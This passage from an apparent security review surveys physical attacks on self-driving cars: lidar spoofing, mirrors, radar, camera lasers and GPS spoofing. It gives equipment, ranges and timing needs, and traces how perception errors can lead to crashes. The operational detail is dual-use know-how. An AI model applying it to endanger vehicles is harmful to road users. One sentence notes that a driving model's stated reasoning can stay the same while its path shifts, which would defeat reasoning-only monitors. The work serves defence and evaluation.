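With better optics and timing, the team injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's scan at distances of up to 10 metres, indoors and outdoors. The points covered more than 80° of the scan, and the team could arrange them into a recognisable car, person or word. Points landed within about 10 centimetres of their intended position in a single scan and shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. An attacker with this much control could imitate a nearby car directly, without relying on a detector that accepts objects made up of only a few points.

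Of the seven lidars in the injection tests, only the VLP-16 allowed this. The table shows how many false points the team added to each lidar in those tests.

| Lidar | Feature that affects spoofing | False points | Attacker can choose the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
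| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The VLP-32c is protected by accident, because a single false pulse reaches both of its active channels and false points therefore always come in pairs at the same distance. Many newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random, originally to avoid interference from nearby lidars. If the firing time shifts unpredictably by up to 100 nanoseconds, a false point can land anywhere along a 15-metre line. The attacker may still add thousands of points, as on the Horizon, but they form a random cloud. Pulse fingerprinting gives each pulse a pattern, such as two flashes with a particular gap between them, and the sensor rejects echoes that lack the pattern.

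Sato and colleagues conclude that these features make precise injection practically impossible on the newer sensors they tested. Removal is harder to prevent because the attacker only has to destroy a shape, not create one.

### Removal attacks

In 2017 researchers shone a continuous laser at a lidar from 5 metres away and made a metal plate disappear from its data, but the plate was only about 40 centimetres across and the effect lasted less than four seconds. In 2023 Cao and colleagues developed a more practical method. Many lidars discard points that seem too close to be reliable, so the team made points on a real object appear to be that close. They could remove about 4,000 points, which is enough to hide a pedestrian. The attack worked from up to 10 metres away and with the target moving at up to 5 km/h. It requires precise timing, so a lidar that fires its pulses at random intervals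 prevents it.

Another attack from 2023, PLA-LiDAR, could both add and hide objects. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, the researchers tested it with the attacking and target vehicles driving in parallel at similar speeds, at most 15 metres apart. The target barely moved relative to the attacker, so it was much easier to hit than a sensor approaching at speed.

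Sato and colleagues then developed an attack that doesn't need to predict when the lidar will fire. It sends pulses faster than the lidar does, so each measurement in the affected area is likely to pick up a false pulse. The real points scatter to random distances, and objects lose their shape. From 10 metres away, the attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to cover five cars. It worked even when the lidar randomised its pulse timing, but pulse fingerprinting blocked most of it.

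### A car at 60 km/h

Until 2025, the fastest approaching target in a published lidar spoofing test was moving at 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues raised this to 60 km/h, and the range to 110 metres, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The main obstacle was aim, because at 100 metres a small error in direction misses the sensor completely. An ordinary camera could not find a roof-mounted lidar even at 10 metres, so the team located it by the infrared light it emits and built a device that automatically keeps the spoofing beam on the sensor.

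The team tested the device on a private road. It stood 2 metres from the lane, with a pedestrian 10 metres away, also beside the lane. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them, four times at each of six speeds. The team used the simple flooding attack against the Livox Horizon, which has random timing. Against the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, they used a version that fires much more rapidly, but only while the lidar is scanning the pedestrian. This version requires some knowledge of the lidar's scan timing.

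The table gives the results at 60 km/h, alongside how often the detector found the pedestrian when there was no attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: detected without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
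| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

In the Horizon results, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 20 and 30 metres when there was no attack, but the attack hid them in 96% of cases. At 60 km/h a car needs about 20 metres to brake, plus 8 metres if the system takes half a second to respond. A pedestrian who first appears in the point cloud at 20 metres is therefore too close for the car to stop in time.

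At ten scans a second, the car makes about six scans between 30 and 20 metres. If the attack's 96% success rate applied independently to each scan, the detector would still find the pedestrian at least once in about 22% of approaches. One detection might not be enough to start a track, though, so this gives the car little protection.

The AT128 result is convincing beyond 40 metres but not close up. Even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 and 30 metres, so a 50% success rate there is not evidence that the attack worked. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at close range mainly to their device, which sometimes did not fire because it failed to pick up the lidar's light. They expect better equipment to fix this but have not shown that it does.

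In a separate test, the team used a small autonomous vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar, driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it failed to detect the car and drove into it. When the team injected a false wall, the vehicle stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack lasted.

This is system-level success, but on an easier target. The vehicle drove at no more than 5 km/h in the removal test and 15 km/h in the injection test. Its lidar dates from 2017 and lacks both random timing and fingerprinting, and its software detected obstacles by grouping lidar points. Sato and colleagues argue that crashes at higher speeds are very likely feasible, since the attack held up on the car driving at 60 km/h. That inference is reasonable for a vehicle that relies on a single lidar, but much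 less certain for a robotaxi, whose cameras and radar might still detect the pedestrian.

The team suggests that software could recognise the random pattern of a flooded point cloud and slow the car down. This would make a collision less likely, but it would also give an attacker an easy way to disrupt traffic. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that filtering cannot recover the hidden scene, because the real distances are no longer in the point cloud. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform, the complete record of the light that reached the sensor. Most commercial lidars do not make this record available.

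### Shifting the car's estimate of its own position

A driverless car also uses lidar to find its place on a map. In a process called scan matching, the software looks for the position and direction at which the latest scan best fits the map or the previous scans. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) looked for places along a route where an attacker could most easily disrupt this process.

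Some surroundings fix a car's position better than others. In a long tunnel, the walls show exactly how far the car is from each side, but almost nothing about how far along it has driven. Scan-matching software represents this with a matrix,

$$H=\sum_i J_i^{\mathsf T}J_i,$$

where $J_i$ describes how the mismatch at point $i$ changes when the estimated position changes. The eigenvector of $H$ with the smallest eigenvalue, $u$, is the direction in which the scan constrains the position least. For each point, $v_i$ is the direction that the point constrains most. Nagata and colleagues score the importance of a point as

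$$I_i=\lvert u\cdot v_i\rvert .$$

High-scoring points constrain the position estimate where it is weakest. In the tunnel, they might belong to a doorway or a sign projecting from the wall. An attack is most effective where these points cluster within the roughly 80° of the scan that one spoofing device can affect. In simulation, removal attacks from positions chosen this way caused an average error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from random positions. The attacks were much less effective on streets with buildings on all sides, because the undisturbed part of the scan was enough to find the right position.

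Nagata and colleagues then attacked a ground robot with a VLP-32c lidar from up to 50 metres away. They tested three localisation methods.

| Method | Error under removal | Error under injection |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's headline figure, errors above 4.2 metres for all three methods, applies only to removal. But even an error of 2.8 metres is far more than the 29 centimetres that would take a car to the edge of its lane on a local road. Injection was less effective than in the simulations because the device could alter only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

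The robot was easier to attack because the team limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks, and used no inertial sensors or satellite positioning. Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation, so false points in the lidar scan do not affect them. Nagata and colleagues suggested combining inertial sensors with lidar as a defence.

Their next attack cast doubt on that advice. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) targeted places with many landmarks, and two of the three methods it attacked, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already combined lidar with inertial data. Earlier injection attacks created a false curved wall at a fixed distance. Its points pulled the position estimate in many directions, so their effects largely cancelled out. The new attack creates a false flat wall or corner, so that the points pull the same way, and moves it steadily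 towards or away from the car.

The speed of the false wall matters. Scan-matching software discards a pair of points if they are farther apart than a set limit $M$. If the lidar completes a scan every $\Delta t$ seconds, the wall can move at most

$$v_{\max}=\frac{M}{\Delta t}$$

before the software rejects it. With a limit of 1 metre and ten scans a second, that is 10 metres per second. In the simulations, the error was greatest at 9.8 metres per second, and at 4.9 when the team halved the limit. The attack is therefore most effective when the wall moves almost as fast as the software will tolerate.

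Nagata and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it caused an error of at least 3 metres. In simulations on recorded drives, D-SLAMSpoof succeeded 87.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the fixed wall. In an indoor test with a VLP-16 and an inertial sensor, it succeeded almost every time against all three methods. The indoor result comes from running the software 100 times on the data from each experiment, with different random settings, rather than from 100 separate attacks, so it shows only that the software fails consistently on those recordings. The attack depends on a predictable scan pattern, so random timing or fingerprinting should limit it.

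The same paper proposes a defence, ISD-SLAM, which uses inertial data as a separate check. It calculates

$$D=w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}}+w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}},$$

where the two $E$ terms measure how far the lidar-based estimate disagrees with the inertial one about direction and speed, and the $w$ terms are weights. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the car ignores the lidar estimate and navigates by its inertial sensors until the attack ends. It then restarts scan matching from the new position. Keeping the two estimates apart appears to work better than blending them, because a false lidar reading can no longer contaminate the inertial one.

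In simulation, ISD-SLAM detected 97% of the errors that spoofing caused, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be much lower on an ordinary road. The simulations contained many attacks, but if attacks are rare, even occasional false alarms will outnumber real ones. A brief false alarm would do little harm, but during a longer one, small inertial errors add up and the car gradually loses track of its position. The best weights also depend on the route, and Nagata and colleagues do not yet have a good way to choose them for an unfamiliar one.

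### Mirrors

Random timing and fingerprinting both help a lidar reject light from other lasers, but they don't help against a mirror, which sends back the lidar's own pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested mirrors that cost about $60 in total and needed no electronics.

When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits something else and returns the same way, the lidar assumes that it travelled in a straight line. It records a distance of

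$$d_{\text{measured}}=d_{LM}+d_{MS},$$

the distance from lidar to mirror plus the distance from mirror to the second surface. If a mirror is 5 metres away and reflects a wall 3 metres from it, the lidar places a wall 8 metres away, behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object by sending the pulses away from it, towards the ground or the sky.

The researchers used a Kia Soul with an Ouster OS1-128 lidar and Autoware. To hide an object, they placed a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from the stationary car. The cone vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried, and Autoware marked the space as free.

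This is less alarming than it sounds, because the mirror has to stand between the car and the cone, and anyone who can put it there could take the cone away instead. A mirror might still be worse than a missing cone, since the car could hit the mirror, but a camera has a good chance of detecting that something is in the road.

For the appearing attack, the team put up to six mirror tiles at the corner of a junction. Two tiles produced an object that Autoware labelled "unknown". Autoware detected a car with 65% confidence when there were four tiles and 74% when there were six. The team then let Autoware drive a test car towards the six tiles at 8 km/h, and it stopped for the false car at all three mirror angles. At 30°, the false car appeared only when the test car was within a few metres, so the test car stopped suddenly in the middle of the turn. At 60°, the false car appeared earlier and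 the test car stopped before the junction.

Yahia and colleagues also report rear-end collisions, but only in simulation. The simulated car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind it, controlled by a simple driver model, did not stop in time. A real driver might leave a larger gap or react sooner. There is good evidence for the stops at low speed in clear, dry weather.

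A camera would show a mirror at the corner where the lidar reports a car. But cameras also miss real cars in poor light, so it is hard to decide which sensor to trust. The team tried a thermal camera, which showed no temperature difference where the lidar reported the false car. In the hiding attack, the mirror stood out as a cool rectangle against the warm road, though that contrast could be much weaker on a hot day.

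### Radar

Car radars typically send out a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp, and calculate distance from the delay of the echo. An attacker who imitates the chirp can create a false object or make a real one appear at the wrong distance or angle. A strong enough signal can also drown out real echoes.

Attackers have a natural advantage in signal strength. A real echo spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance. A false signal travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square. When the distance doubles, the real echo becomes sixteen times weaker, while a false signal sent from the object's position becomes only four times weaker.

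Zhang and colleagues report that some attacks require knowledge of the radar's waveform, while others estimate it from a few observed chirps and predict the next ones. In one experiment, researchers replaced the transmitter with passive tags of a specially structured material, which could both create and hide objects. According to the survey, distance is an important limit because a weak signal cannot hide real objects. Making an object appear to move convincingly also requires a continuous sequence of false signals. These attacks also matter for many ordinary cars, which use radar for automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings.

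### Light aimed at cameras

A camera can't distinguish a scene's own light from light an attacker adds. A laser can distort the image enough for the software to misread a traffic light, which could make a car break a traffic rule. Bright lights can disrupt depth estimation, making an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is.

Some cameras record infrared light, which people cannot see, so an infrared laser shone on a traffic sign can create a bright patch that appears only in the camera image. The patch acts like a sticker, but the attacker can switch it on as a particular car approaches and off afterwards. A filter that blocks infrared should prevent this, though it would also make the camera somewhat less sensitive at night.

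Zhang and colleagues list experiments in which infrared light created false objects, disrupted the recognition of traffic signals or shifted a car's estimate of its position. They rate the attacker's control over the resulting error as only moderate. All these attacks also depend on the surrounding light, since a beam that dominates the image at night may barely show up in sunlight.

### False satellite positions

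GPS and other satellite positioning receivers calculate their position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. An attacker can transmit imitations that match the real signals in frequency, phase and timing. In a "carry-off" attack, the attacker first aligns the false signals with the real ones, gradually makes them stronger, and then shifts the receiver's calculated position without an obvious jump.

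A driverless car combines the satellite position with lidar, inertial sensors and its map, so a false satellite position often has little effect. Shen and colleagues found that the combined estimate sometimes relies heavily on the satellite signal because the other sources are temporarily less certain. By waiting for such a moment, they could make the error grow until the car would leave the road.

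Zhang and colleagues say such attacks are often accurate only to within a few metres at best. That gives an attacker poor control over steering a car towards a particular object. The attack can still cause a lane departure if the rest of the system accepts the false position, because an error of less than a metre is enough.

An attack on satellite positioning can also affect lidar. A car moves while its lidar completes a scan, and some systems use the satellite position to correct the resulting distortion. Li and colleagues showed that false positions could make this correction distort the point cloud, even though the lidar was working normally.

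### What each attack requires

The attacks differ greatly in how much an attacker has to know and how accurately they have to aim.

| Attack | Equipment | Position and aim | Knowledge of the target | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar injection with a chosen shape | Laser synchronised with the lidar | Clear view of the sensor | Exact scan pattern | A few scans may cause braking |
| Lidar removal by flooding | Laser with automatic tracking | Clear view from up to 110 m | Wavelength, plus scan timing if the lidar uses fingerprinting | Most of the approach |
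| Lidar attack on localisation | Laser with automatic tracking | Chosen spot, within 50 m in the robot test | Route and lidar model | Many scans in a row |
| Mirrors | Mirrors costing about $60 | Fixed, at a suitable angle | Likely path of the car | As long as the car is in the right place |
| False radar signals | Radio transmitter or passive tags | Close enough for a strong signal | Waveform, known or estimated | Continuous if the object must move |
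| Light aimed at a camera | Laser, infrared source or bright lamp | Clear view of the camera or sign | Camera's sensitivity to the light | Several images in a row |
| False satellite position | Radio transmitter | Within range, without precise aim | Real signals and, ideally, how the car combines its sensors | Gradual |

Injecting a false object is easier to sustain than removing a real one, because a false wall needs to appear in only a few scans to make a car brake. To hide a pedestrian while a car approaches from 70 metres away to 20 at 60 km/h, an attacker has to keep the beam on the car almost continuously for three seconds. The 2025 device did this on a straight, flat road, with the height of the lidar known in advance. It could aim only from side to side, so a hill or a bump might have made it miss. It also tracked only one lidar at a time, although Sato and colleagues point out that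 several devices could attack several lidars.

Sato and colleagues describe their equipment as costly, and there are simpler ways to attack a robotaxi. Someone who only wants to stop one could stand in front of it, and someone who wants to cause a crash could throw a rock. The team replies that some attackers may want to discredit the technology, and a crash that looks like the car's own mistake would serve that purpose better. This is plausible, but experiments on a test road can't measure attackers' motives. Before publishing, the team warned companies that use lidar in their automated vehicles, since some may already have defences that outsiders cannot see.

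## From a perception error to a crash

A misread sign or a false obstacle harms someone only if several more things go wrong. The error has to outlast the software's checks and make the car do something dangerous. Nobody must correct it in time, and there must be something to hit. Let $a$ be the attack frequency, the number of attempted attacks a car meets per mile. The rate of harm per mile is then

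$$h=a\;P(F)\;P(S\mid F)\;P(D\mid S)\;P(N\mid D)\;P(H\mid N).$$

The probabilities all apply to a single attempted attack. $F$ means that the attack fools perception, $S$ that the error survives tracking and fusion, $D$ that the vehicle acts dangerously, $N$ that nobody recovers the situation, and $H$ that harm follows. Each event can happen only if the one before it has.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack fools perception 90% of the time and the other four probabilities are 30%, 50%, 40% and 50%. The product is 2.7%, so about one attempt in 37 ends in harm, despite the 90% success rate. Most published success rates measure at most $P(F)$. Many measure the share of images a model misreads, whereas $P(F)$ is the share of approaches on which the car never recognises the sign.

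Multiplying the factors is valid only if they all come from the same attack on the same vehicle. One false input can defeat several safeguards at once. In the Camry test of the Dirty Road Patch, for example, the lane departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same false lines as the steering. An attacker can also design a pattern to work against the whole chain, which raises several factors together.

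### Tracking and the point of braking

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether stop-sign attacks would make a complete driving system run the sign. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three earlier attacks: RP2, the attack of Zhao and colleagues, and the attack of Jia and colleagues. They filmed the signs at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them in each distance range. Then they drove a simulated car through a model of San Francisco and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the measured rates. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from openpilot.

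The most effective attack made the detector it targeted miss the sign in 71.2% of frames. Yet at speeds from 25 to 35 mph where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line. The attacks were weakest at the distances that mattered most for braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres one detector still found the sign altered by Zhao and colleagues' method 90.4% of the time. The tracker was therefore already following the sign reliably before the car had to brake.

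The 71.2% figure also makes the stickers look more effective than they were. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and the detector, an early version of YOLO, could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, was 66.4%, so the stickers added only 4.8 percentage points.

The absence of violations is also weaker evidence than it seems. The team ran each combination of attack and speed ten times, and zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The simulation also treated each frame as independent, whereas real misses tend to cluster, and a tracker drops a sign only after several misses in a row. The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. With Apollo's tracking settings, the attack of Jia and colleagues caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph when the car braked at 3.4 m/s²,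 and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². The gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the stickers work better.

### Attacks designed for a moving car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take account of the car's motion. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=fL/D$ wide in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at a steady speed $v$ and the camera takes $\eta$ pictures a second, the number of pictures per unit of apparent size is

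$$\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2}.$$

The sign therefore looks small in most of the pictures. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns as if every size were equally common. The new design weights the sizes by this formula. It covers only the distances from the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign to the last point at which the car can still stop, because recognising the sign after that is too late.

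| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original design | Frames missed, new design | Runs crossing the stop line, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

With the original designs, the car crossed the line in none of these cases. For RP2, the share of missed frames rose by only 17 percentage points, but the car went from never crossing the line to always crossing it. Tracking compensates almost completely for scattered misses, but gives no protection once the misses last long enough for the tracker to delete the sign. An attack's average success over all frames is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the car.

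The weak effect of the earlier attacks may also be specific to stop signs. Wang and colleagues tested a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector by editing the pattern into videos. Even the original pattern made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. None of these simulations included lidar or a map that already contained the sign.

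In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found that false objects must also persist. They disguised a stop-sign pattern as a flower and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. One pedestrian wearing the whole pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two standing pedestrians who each wore half. When the two walked beside the car and stayed in its view, it stopped completely in up to half the runs. The memory for signs that Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars could make such an attack easier.

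### Two attacks followed through the chain

Zhang and colleagues draw each attack in their survey as a graph. The nodes are errors, such as a missed object or a wrong position, and each arrow carries a condition that must hold for the error to spread. Two experts independently drew a graph for each attack and then reconciled their versions. The graphs contain no probabilities, so a complete path shows that a crash is possible, not that it is likely.

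In one example, an attacker uses false lidar echoes to create a ghost vehicle and make a car brake hard. For this to work, the detector has to accept the false points as a vehicle, the fusion step has to give the lidar more weight than the camera, and the ghost has to appear close in front of the moving car. The attack usually fails to meet the last condition. Nearby real objects return dense, detailed point clouds, which Zhang and colleagues judge difficult to imitate within 5 metres against modern lidars and robust detectors.

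The same attacker could instead create a ghost that starts farther away and moves. The tracker links its positions, the prediction software extends its movement into the car's path, and the planner brakes for the predicted conflict. Zhang and colleagues consider this feasible with existing equipment. But Apollo smooths the recorded movement of objects before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for one that is barely moving. Researchers who connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor in a laboratory can easily leave out small protections like these.

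One path to a collision starts with a physical object whose shape hides it from the camera and the lidar at the same time. Cao and colleagues demonstrated such an object in 2021. Fusion cannot recover the object because neither sensor detects it. The object stays in the road, so the error can last throughout the approach. The planner then treats the space as free, and the car drives into the object. Radar or a separate emergency brake could still prevent the collision, but the graph covers only the camera and the lidar.

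### When fusion fails to help

If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data alone, the camera may still detect the pedestrian, in which case the attack fails. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. The published results for the other 55 therefore don't account for one of the main safeguards in a robotaxi.

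However, fusion software has to decide how far to trust each sensor, and an attacker can exploit that decision. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers altered only the lidar data, but placed the false points so that the lidar dominated the combined result. Fusion also depends on timing. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded lidar data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They imposed the delay themselves and did not attack a sensor, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause such a delay.

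### Maps and planned routes

A map that already records a stop sign is a strong defence against attacks that hide the sign. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack on sign recognition can end in a traffic violation only if the car has no map data. A map gives less protection against a fake stop sign, because road workers put up real signs that are not on the map, so the car cannot ignore every unmapped sign.

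Knowing the route can also protect a car's steering from attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. They knew the internals of each program's neural network but did not alter the rest of its code. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane or make it miss a turn failed at first, even though they changed the network's predicted path.

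Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, compare the predicted path with the GPS position of the next point on the route. If the two differ too much, the car steers towards the route point instead. Wong and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane. Once they switched off this rule in TCP, their patches could steer the car out of its lane. The patches failed against NEAT even without the rule, probably because of how its controller converts a path into steering.

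Maps help less with false obstacles than with steering errors because a route shows where the road goes, but not whether something is standing in it. A car that ignored its camera because the map showed a clear road would run people over. However, a false obstacle usually causes an unnecessary stop rather than sending the car into the wrong lane.

### Emergency braking

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens once perception is wrong. They ran openpilot in a simulator and inserted errors as large as those produced by earlier attacks. One error made the car in front seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was, and another bent the planned path by 3%. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. This slightly overstates the attacks' effect, because openpilot also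 had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car in front stopped suddenly.

The table shows the share of accidents that different safeguards prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance | False steering path | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking that uses the deceived data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
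| Driver, limits on commands, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it had its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth of them when it used the data the attack had falsified. An evaluator therefore needs to know both whether a car has emergency braking and whether an attack on the main perception system also affects the sensor that emergency braking uses.

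Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Against both errors together, the simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding the other protections reduced this to 52%. The emergency brake had priority over the driver and sometimes blocked a steering correction that the car needed. The exact percentages should be read with caution because the driver, oddly, did better against both errors together than against either one alone. The fixed rules that govern the simulated driver may be responsible.

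### End-to-end driving models

Recent studies have tested end-to-end models in a closed loop, where the car's response to one image changes the next one. The results are mixed and don't support a general rule that attacks fade before they affect the driving.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the cameras of two models that also use lidar. They simulated three kinds of interference, including the blur that sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. Continuous blur reduced the score of one model, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.13. Its lidar worked normally throughout, so feeding a second sensor into the same network did not provide an independent check.

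When the blur affected only every eleventh image, Transfuser finished the route but scored 36, a penalty equal to that for hitting two vehicles. The other model, Interfuser, which has a separate safety controller, scored 70, equivalent to the penalty for running one red light. It scored 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and 100 under some attacks. All the runs used one route of 1.1 kilometres, so the collapse under continuous blur is convincing, but the smaller differences may be due to chance.

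An attack can also have a high success rate but change the collision rate only modestly. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a simulated physical patch had a 100% success rate against four end-to-end planners on one recorded drive. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of them, and from 8.3% to 25% for a third. These percentages would be consistent with one to four collisions in a dozen scenes, which is too few to measure the increase precisely. A patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one planner, but didn't change its collision rate.

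*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that an attack can last. Sun, Li and colleagues used a changing display on a vehicle ahead to divert simulated cars from most of the routes they tested. They also tested the method on a small model car. Their targets included TCP, whose route rule had overridden the effect of Wong and colleagues' fixed patches. Such a rule may therefore protect a car better against a fixed pattern than against an attacker who can respond to the car's movements. Neither experiment used a commercial vehicle.

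Small errors can also accumulate without a responsive attacker. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) added random typing errors to the text instructions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which describe their reasoning before they choose a path. The disturbance was digital, but the test shows how to measure a physical attack fairly. Simulated drives vary even without interference, so the researchers counted the interference as successful only if the extra deviation persisted over several steps. They found such deviations in up to 72% of the closed-loop runs, and collisions increased. Sometimes the path changed greatly while the stated reasoning changed little, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss some failures.

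### Other road users

A car that misses a stop sign won't hit anything if the junction is empty. Suppose crossing cars arrive at random, on average once every 30 seconds, and the car that missed the sign blocks their path for two seconds. The chance that at least one arrives in that time is $1-e^{-2/30}$, or about 6%. If they arrive every five seconds on average, the chance is 33%. Some of those drivers would brake or swerve, so the chance of a collision is lower.

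Whether a sudden stop causes a crash depends mainly on the vehicle behind. If both cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision when its gap, measured in seconds, is longer than its driver's reaction time. A two-second gap is enough for a driver who reacts in a second and a half, but not for one who takes more than two seconds because they are looking at a phone.

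These chances make harm less likely on average, but an attacker can choose a busy junction or a road where drivers follow closely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks that affect planning indirectly, such as those causing misread signs or delayed detections, lead to braking or collisions only in carefully designed scenarios. This is more reassuring about patterns left at random places than about an attacker who studies a location first.

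### What supervision does to a crash rate

In a supervised car, the driver is part of the chain. If the system makes $e$ dangerous errors per mile and the driver fails to correct a share $m$ of them, the crash rate from those errors is

$$r=e\,m.$$

Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its drivers correct 99% of those errors. Another makes one every 100,000 miles, but its drivers correct only 90%. Both have one crash per million miles, so the crash rate alone can't distinguish them. Without drivers, the first would have 100 crashes per million miles and the second would have 10.

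Deception can change both factors. At an altered sign or marking, the system may make the same error on nearly every pass. A driver who corrects nearly all of the system's ordinary errors could also correct far fewer of these, because a sudden swerve on an easy road gives less warning than a mistake at a junction where the driver already expects trouble. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, drivers who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents from a false steering path, while those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%.

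A low crash rate under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how the same software would handle an attack in a driverless taxi. Records of when drivers took over would help separate the software's contribution from the driver's, but if a driver braked early, the records can't show whether the car would have stopped by itself.

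## Why a low average failure rate does not bound failure on chosen inputs

The crash rate over hundreds of millions of driverless miles estimates how often the cars fail on average across the situations they ordinarily meet. An attacker chooses the situation, so a low crash rate does not show that the cars are hard to fool.

### Averages over scenes

Let $x$ describe everything in one mile of driving that could affect the outcome, such as the road, the light, the signs and the other road users. Call this a scene, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the car fails in it. A failure can be a crash of any stated severity. The operating distribution $P$ is the mix of scenes that a fleet meets, each weighted by how often it occurs. The average failure rate per mile is then

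$$R_P=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x).$$

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) defines a car's accident rate in the same way. Dividing crashes by miles estimates $R_P$ if the miles are a fair sample of $P$.

An attacker produces scenes with different probabilities, $Q(x)$, and the failure rate in those scenes is

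$$R_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,f(x).$$

The car is the same in both formulas, so $f$ does not change. Only the weights do.

Two hypothetical cars can have the same average crash rate but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can crash them. Car A has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing in every mile, whatever the scene. Car B crashes every time it meets one particular kind of scene, which makes up a millionth of all miles, and never crashes otherwise. Both average one crash per million miles of ordinary driving, so their crash rates would not distinguish them however far they drove. But someone who can recreate Car B's bad scene can crash it at will, while no choice of scene would raise Car A's chance of crashing above one in a million per mile.

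Kalra and Paddock assumed every mile has the same chance of failure, $F$, when they calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safe. Their formula still works when miles differ, as long as each is an independent draw from the same mix, because the chance of failure in a randomly drawn mile is $R_P$. They also named cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their calculation has no separate term for them, so attacks affect the result only as often as they occur in the miles driven.

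### The density-ratio bound

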